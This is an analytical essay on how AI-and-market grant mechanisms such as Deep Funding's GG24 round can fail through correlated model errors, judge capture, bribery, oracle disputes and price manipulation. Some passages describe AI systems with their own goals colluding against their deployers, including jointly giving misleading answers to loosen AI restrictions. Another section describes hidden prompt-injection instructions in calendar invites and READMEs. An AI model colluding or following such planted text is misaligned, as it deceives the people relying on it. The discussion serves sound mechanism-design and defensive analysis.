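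Real models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

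Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is more like judging software projects. They compared each model's ratings with a human's, and the differences typically had a correlation of about 0.65 between models. With that correlation, 20 competitors are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how similar the models' own mistakes are, because any error in the human's rating of a résumé affects the difference for every model.

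A vote among models does little to correct mistakes they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. This is a good argument for human judges, since they can find the best model by scoring a sample of answers and a vote can't identify it. However, choosing between the models doesn't help with the 1.6% of questions that all of them got wrong.

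Shared mistakes also make cheating harder to prove, because two entries with nearly identical errors may not have the same owner. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Many competitors will also build on the same model. If 12 of 20 entrants do, their entries will share that model's blind spots, even though each entry has a different owner. If the model had goals of its own, the 12 entries would share those too.

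### Competitors much smarter than the judges

AI systems with goals of their own might collude against the people who deploy them. Eric Drexler argued that designers can make this very difficult, even among superintelligent systems that nobody trusts individually. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed getting trustworthy answers from groups of such systems, and the later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* repeats the argument with new comments.

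Drexler lists conditions that help collusion:

- There are few systems.
- The plan works even if some of them refuse to take part.
- They have similar histories and goals.
- They can communicate freely.
- They make repeated decisions and can see what the others did.
- They all know that these conditions hold.

The opposite conditions make collusion difficult, and Drexler thinks designers would mostly choose them anyway. To get good answers, they would want some systems to propose ideas and different ones to look for faults, and any one critic could expose a lie. To get stable results, they would use fixed models that treat each problem as new.

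An open contest meets some of these conditions. It can have many competitors, and a single accurate one can ruin a cartel's plan. But the competitors rely on similar models, the rounds repeat, and everyone can see the rules and the leaderboard. Organisers could publish less about each round, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check that the contest is run fairly. Organisers could also require systems to answer without memory of earlier rounds, though the systems' owners would still remember them and could collude. In Cahyono's experiment, wiping both agents' memories ended the collusion in every case.

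Critics reply that if 20 systems much smarter than us would all do better by cooperating, it is naive to think we can prevent it. The systems might not even need to exchange messages, because each could predict what the others would do and cooperate if they seemed likely to cooperate too. This would be especially easy for copies of one model. People couldn't join such an agreement, because they can't predict the systems nearly as well.

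A prize doesn't fully resolve this objection. It sets the competitors against each other over money, but they might all want something else more, such as fewer restrictions on AI. They could all give the same misleading answer to a question that affects those restrictions and compete honestly for the prize on everything else. Even if their biases cancel out as the mixture condition requires, the majority could compensate a dissenter for keeping quiet.

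Drexler claims that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. Designers can count all copies of a model as a single source. They can also give a system one question with no context, including no information about who else is answering or whether anyone will check. It is a matter of judgment whether such measures would work against systems far more capable than today's, and the answer may depend on the number of systems. One intermediate view is that a large, carefully designed group could resist collusion, but two debaters would become increasingly likely to collude as their abilities grew.

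## Capture of the judges, the rules and the questions

Competitors make money by predicting what the judges will say, so anyone who can influence the judges doesn't need to influence the AI systems. People who pick the questions, reject judgments, choose the scoring rule or decide what to do with the final answer have similar power. GG24 left many of these decisions to a few people, even though it was supposed to rely mostly on its market.

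The list of projects is an example. The trial's winning model chose much of the list, but people supplied its candidates, removed 27 of its picks by hand and admitted the trial's 44 projects without checking them. A place on the list was worth about $3,600 on average, and a project left off got no grant of its own, whatever the judges would have thought of it.

The definition of a project also matters. GG24's questions were about individual code repositories, and its organisers acknowledge in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* that this hurt Grow the Pie, an Ethereum analytics site. Grow the Pie splits its code across three repositories, none of which was good enough to qualify alone.

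The proposed bond for new projects, which would rise with every nomination, would take some discretion away from the organisers. However, a project could protect its bond by buying claims on itself, and rich projects could enter late more easily than poor ones.

Anyone with an ENS name, a kind of username on Ethereum, could be a judge in GG24, but a three-person committee decides which judgments count. The committee can add members by a vote of two to one. Two of the three come from the Dev Tools Guild, whose software was among the projects carried over from the trial. The third is Mehta, one of the organisers who added Deep Funding's own repository. Qualified people without such ties are hard to find in a small community, and there is no sign that any of the three has favoured projects they have ties to. The organisers call the committee a stopgap, say that it "holds significant power",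 and have asked for advice on its design.

A committee can change the result even if every judge is honest. Each GG24 project appears in about four comparisons. Suppose the judges' ratios scatter by a factor of 4, and the committee rejects the least favourable of a project's four judgments for weak reasoning. This raises the project's weight by about 60% on average, if the other projects' weights stay the same. The organisers plan to report what share of judgments the committee accepts, but that wouldn't reveal this kind of bias. If they also published the rejected judgments, anyone could recompute the weights with them included.

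Anyone who can choose the scoring rule after seeing the judgments has similar power. In the earlier example of nine judges who said 2 and one who said 999, switching from Huber loss to squared error raises the best ratio from 2.2 to 3.7. Organisers can avoid suspicion by publishing the formula before the judging starts.

### What a bribe can buy

About 20 people made most of GG24's 200 comparisons of main projects, so each of them helped to steer an average of $17,500. They were unpaid, and a modest bribe could have tempted them. A corrupt judge could also have made sure to judge the project they were bribed to favor, because the Verdict app let judges choose three of their ten projects.

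Buterin argues that the design can counter bribery by spreading each judge's influence thinly and making it hard to trace to any one beneficiary. If judgments only decide which submissions to trust, a false answer about one project slightly changes every project's grant, so a briber who pays for that answer gets only a little of the benefit.

How thinly the influence spreads depends on the size of the sample. When a least-squares fit matches weights to judgments, each judgment pulls the fitted answer to its own question part of the way towards it. On average, that part equals the number of quantities the fit can adjust, divided by the number of judgments. If a judge overstates one ratio tenfold, the fitted ratio between those two projects therefore typically grows by a factor of:

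10^(adjustable quantities / judgments)

With 200 judgments, this gives:

| What the judgments determine | Adjustable quantities | Effect of one tenfold exaggeration on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A mixture of 2 submissions | 1 | 1.2% larger |
| A mixture of 30 submissions | 29 | 40% larger |
| The weights of 98 projects directly | 97 | 3.1 times as large |

(The first two rows assume that the organisers mix the logarithms of the weights. A ban on negative coefficients would leave many of the 30 submissions out of the mixture, so 40% is probably too high.)

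If the judgments set the weights directly, the exaggeration raises an average project's grant by about 75%, or $2,700. With two submissions, it adds about $20. So Buterin's reply is right when there are many judgments and few submissions, but a contest with many submissions and few judgments loses much of this protection against exaggeration.

Making influence hard to trace also has a drawback. If a bribe changes which submission wins, perhaps half of the 98 projects will get larger grants. The briber can't easily predict that effect, but it also makes it hard for an investigator to tell who paid the bribe.

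### Secret, random or well known

Yeung and colleagues suggest hiding the judges' identities or choosing the judges late, which helps against bribery as well as bias because a briber has to find the judges. But a secret judge can still approach a project and offer to sell an answer. Gasquez points out that nobody can be sure a secret panel is diverse, and wants public judges who have a reputation to lose. These judges risk more by taking a bribe, but they are also easier for a briber to find.

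The judge and the briber must also each be able to check that the other has kept the bargain. A secret ballot makes this difficult because a judge can't prove how she answered. Publishing each judgment, even without names, undoes much of that protection because the briber can ask for an unusual ratio, such as 37, and look for it in the data. Organisers could instead publish the average of several judgments on each pair, but most pairs in the trial had only one judge.

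Choosing judges at random works well if the pool is large. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets that run on blockchains, recommends secret ballots, panels drawn from part of the pool, and larger panels on appeal for a higher fee. Someone who has bribed 10% of the pool will control a majority of a random panel of five 0.9% of the time, and a majority of a panel of 15 about 0.003% of the time.

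This protection disappears if one person can join the pool many times. Someone who adds 500 invented judges to a pool of 500 honest ones will control half of all panels. Usernames do little to prevent this, so organisers would have to verify that the people in the pool are real. GG24 had only 20 active judges, which is hardly enough to draw panels from.

### A wrong verdict on Ukraine

Polymarket, the betting site, has had more experience than Deep Funding with disputed verdicts. It leaves disputes to UMA, a service whose token holders vote on the answer, with more votes for those who hold more. A dispute in March 2025 was over whether Ukraine would accept a minerals deal with the United States by the end of that month. Bettors had traded about $7 million on the question. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that there was no qualifying agreement. Somebody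 proposed "yes" anyway, somebody else challenged it, and the token holders voted for "yes".

Many users suspected that one large token holder had swung the vote, according to CoinDesk reporter Malwa (2025). Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon but said this wasn't a "market failure" that justified refunds.

UMA's voting system penalises people who vote with the minority, on the theory that honest voters will converge on the truth. But a voter who sees a few large token holders backing a false answer may expect it to win and join them to avoid the penalty. When the survey came out, the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 more than 65%, enough to pass a proposal.

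Many voters also bet on the questions they decide. A Wall Street Journal analysis, carried in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. Over a year, at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. UMA's foundation replied that it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money.

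One voter, known as Scout, openly defended betting on disputes while voting on them. Scout argued that voters without a stake spend at most five minutes on research, while bettors are motivated to find the best answer. Bettors do have a reason to look for evidence, but mainly evidence that supports their own bets, and they could submit it without having a vote. Maintainers in Deep Funding, who know a lot about their own projects and have an interest in the result, could also submit evidence without voting.

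Large stakes are another protection. Liu and colleagues propose that voters put up money that they lose if a later review finds they voted for a wrong answer. The total must be at least:

possible gain from a wrong answer / share of votes needed to win

If a wrong answer is worth $650,000 to somebody and it takes 65% of the votes to win, voters must put up a total of $1 million. A group large enough to force the wrong answer then has at least $650,000 to lose. The formula gets more complicated when voters pledge the same money to several markets. Under UMA's present system, the main penalty is that a bad verdict may lower the value of the token, and the size of that loss isn't tied to what the attacker gains. *SoK* adds that a lower token price makes the next attack cheaper.

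The proposal depends on reviewers who can identify a wrong vote. They can probably do this for a mineral deal, but honest judges in Deep Funding's trial often disagreed about which of two projects mattered more. Large fines for disagreement would punish many honest judges and drive others away. A captured panel would also be harder to notice, because no public event would show that its votes were wrong.

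People can also capture the rules or the evidence without touching the votes. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers on Polymarket, or about 1%. But the same data contain 1,549 official clarifications of a question's rules. When Nechepurenko matched clarifications to requests for an answer, in 83% of the matches the clarification came after the request was created and before anyone proposed an answer. A clarification can prevent a dispute, but it can also change which bets win.

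a16z crypto's *What to do when prediction markets fail*, from a venture investor, describes a market on control of territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result. Deep Funding's judges see figures on how widely people use each project, and a project that can inflate those figures may not need to bribe anyone.

### Text written to fool the AIs

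Projects can also try to manipulate the AI systems directly. In September 2025, Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch, showed how an attacker could steal someone's private emails through ChatGPT by sending them a calendar invitation with hidden instructions. When the person asked ChatGPT to look at their calendar, it followed the instructions.

Buterin responded that the same thing would happen to an AI system in charge of grants. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reports his warning that people would put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its rules) and "gimme all the money" in as many places as they could. Buterin instead proposed an open market of models in which anyone can trigger a spot check by a human jury. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"* adds that language models would help the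 jurors.

Having varied competitors helps if most of them aren't fooled. Suppose submissions from 20 competitors count equally, and a hidden instruction makes some competitors give a project 10% of the money instead of 1%. If it fools five, the average rises to 3.25%, but the median stays at 1%. If 12 competitors use the same model and the instruction fools them all, the average rises to 6.4% and the median to 10%. The median therefore protects well against a trick that works on a few systems, but it can be worse than the average when the trick works on most of them.

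Human checks give competitors a reason to look for hidden instructions, because a submission affected by one gets a worse score if the judges examine that project. In a staked market, anyone who finds the instruction can also profit by betting against the inflated price. Neither incentive works if the instruction misleads the judges too. According to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, GG24's judges read AI summaries based partly on each project's README, the file in which developers introduce their own software. If a hidden instruction in that file changed the summary, competitors who had correctly ignored it could lose money. At least some judges should therefore look at the projects without AI help.

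Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, thought developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. His main objection to Buterin's alternative was that the best use of public funding has no correct answer that could settle a bet, which is why Deep Funding has to rely on its judges' verdicts.

### Does manipulation just make honest traders richer?

GG24's organisers argue that attempts to game the market make it more resilient. A project that pushes up its own price overpays for the claims, and whoever trades against it profits from the loss. Gitcoin makes a similar argument about projects that bribe their communities to support them.

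The size of the loss matters, because a project that raises its price can also get a larger grant. GG24 has $350,000 to divide, so one percentage point is worth $3,500, including the part that goes to the project's dependencies. Suppose the market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b = $10,000, and a project's price is 1%, exactly the share that the judges will give it. To push the price to 2%, the project buys about 7,030 claims:

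- It pays $102 for the claims.
- The judges' answers make them worth $70.
- It loses $31 (after rounding).

Anyone who pushes the price back to 1% can expect to earn about the same $31. If nobody does, the project has spent $31 to get $3,500. The attempt is worthwhile if the higher price has more than about a 0.9% chance of lasting until the market closes.

Correcting the price also takes much more money than distorting it. Unless a trader already owns claims on the project, betting against it means buying 7,030 claims on each of the other projects. That costs about $6,930, for an expected profit of 0.45%, which a bank deposit at 5% a year would earn in 33 days. The trade also carries some risk. If the judges' answer has a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the trader's profit has a standard deviation of about $35.

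Large distortions are more profitable to correct. If hidden text had fooled competitors into raising the price from 1% to 10%, whoever moved it back would earn about $710. But a project that pushes its own price from 1% to 1.1% loses only 47 cents and gains $350. Hardly anyone would tie up money to earn 47 cents by correcting the price, and such a small change doesn't look suspicious.

GG24's real market uses a different pricing formula, so these figures only illustrate the problem. But its operators reported about $1,500 in trades across the markets, so traders can't be relied on to correct every false price. Gasquez also warned that a last-minute attempt to game the market might be profitable, given how much money is distributed based on the prices.

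Bribing the judges can make manipulating the price profitable even without the larger grant. GG24's grants follow the market prices, and the organisers plan to publish the judgments only after the round ends. A secret bribe therefore changes who wins the bets but doesn't directly change the grant. If a project bribes the judges to give it 2% and buys claims until its price reaches 2%, it gets the larger grant and earns $39 on the claims. An honest trader who pushes the price back to 1% loses that $39.

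### Making manipulation harder

The organisers could increase b to make prices more expensive to move. But b would have to be about $1.12 million for the push from 1% to 2% to lose $3,500. If all 98 prices started equal, the organisers could then lose up to $5.1 million on a round with $350,000 in grants. Small pushes would still be profitable, because the loss grows roughly with the square of the push while the extra grant grows in proportion to it. Pushing the price from 1% to 1.1% would lose about $53 but add $350 to the grant.

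Closing the market at a random time, for example in the final week, is much cheaper. If traders correct a false price within an hour, that price has a 0.6% chance of being the final one, and the push to 2% brings an expected gain of about $21 for a loss of $31. The push becomes profitable again if correction takes longer than about 90 minutes. Using the average price over the week would have the same effect on the expected grant and leave less to luck. Both methods need traders who keep watching the price, and neither does much about a 47-cent mistake that nobody wants to correct.

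Judges can also overrule the market. If the organisers picked 20% of the projects at random and replaced their prices with the judges' weights, the expected gain from a push to 2% would fall only from $3,500 to $2,800. Checking suspicious prices would deter large pushes better, but somebody has to decide what is suspicious. One passage in Gitcoin's rules for GG24 allows an evaluator's judgment to take precedence when manipulation is suspected or volatility is high, while another gives that power to the round operator. A project whose price was overruled would have good reason to ask who made the decision and whether they would have treated a competitor the same way.

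In *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective*, the round's organisers suggest keeping the winning model's forecast in reserve, to replace the round's result if needed. They argue that even the possibility of a switch would discourage attacks, because attackers would know their effort might be wasted. But they also suggest that decision makers could choose among the round's result, a model's forecast and a market's prices according to their own preferences.

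That choice can be worth a lot to a friend of the organisers. Suppose the three lists are equally good, and their grants for the friend's project vary independently with a standard deviation of $1,000. Picking the list with the largest grant gives the project about $850 more on average than picking one at random, for the same reason that a company gains by publishing its best score from several private tests on Arena. The GG23 organisers acknowledge they haven't yet worked out how to stop operators from favouring people they know. They could start by publishing a rule for when each list applies, before anyone sees the lists.
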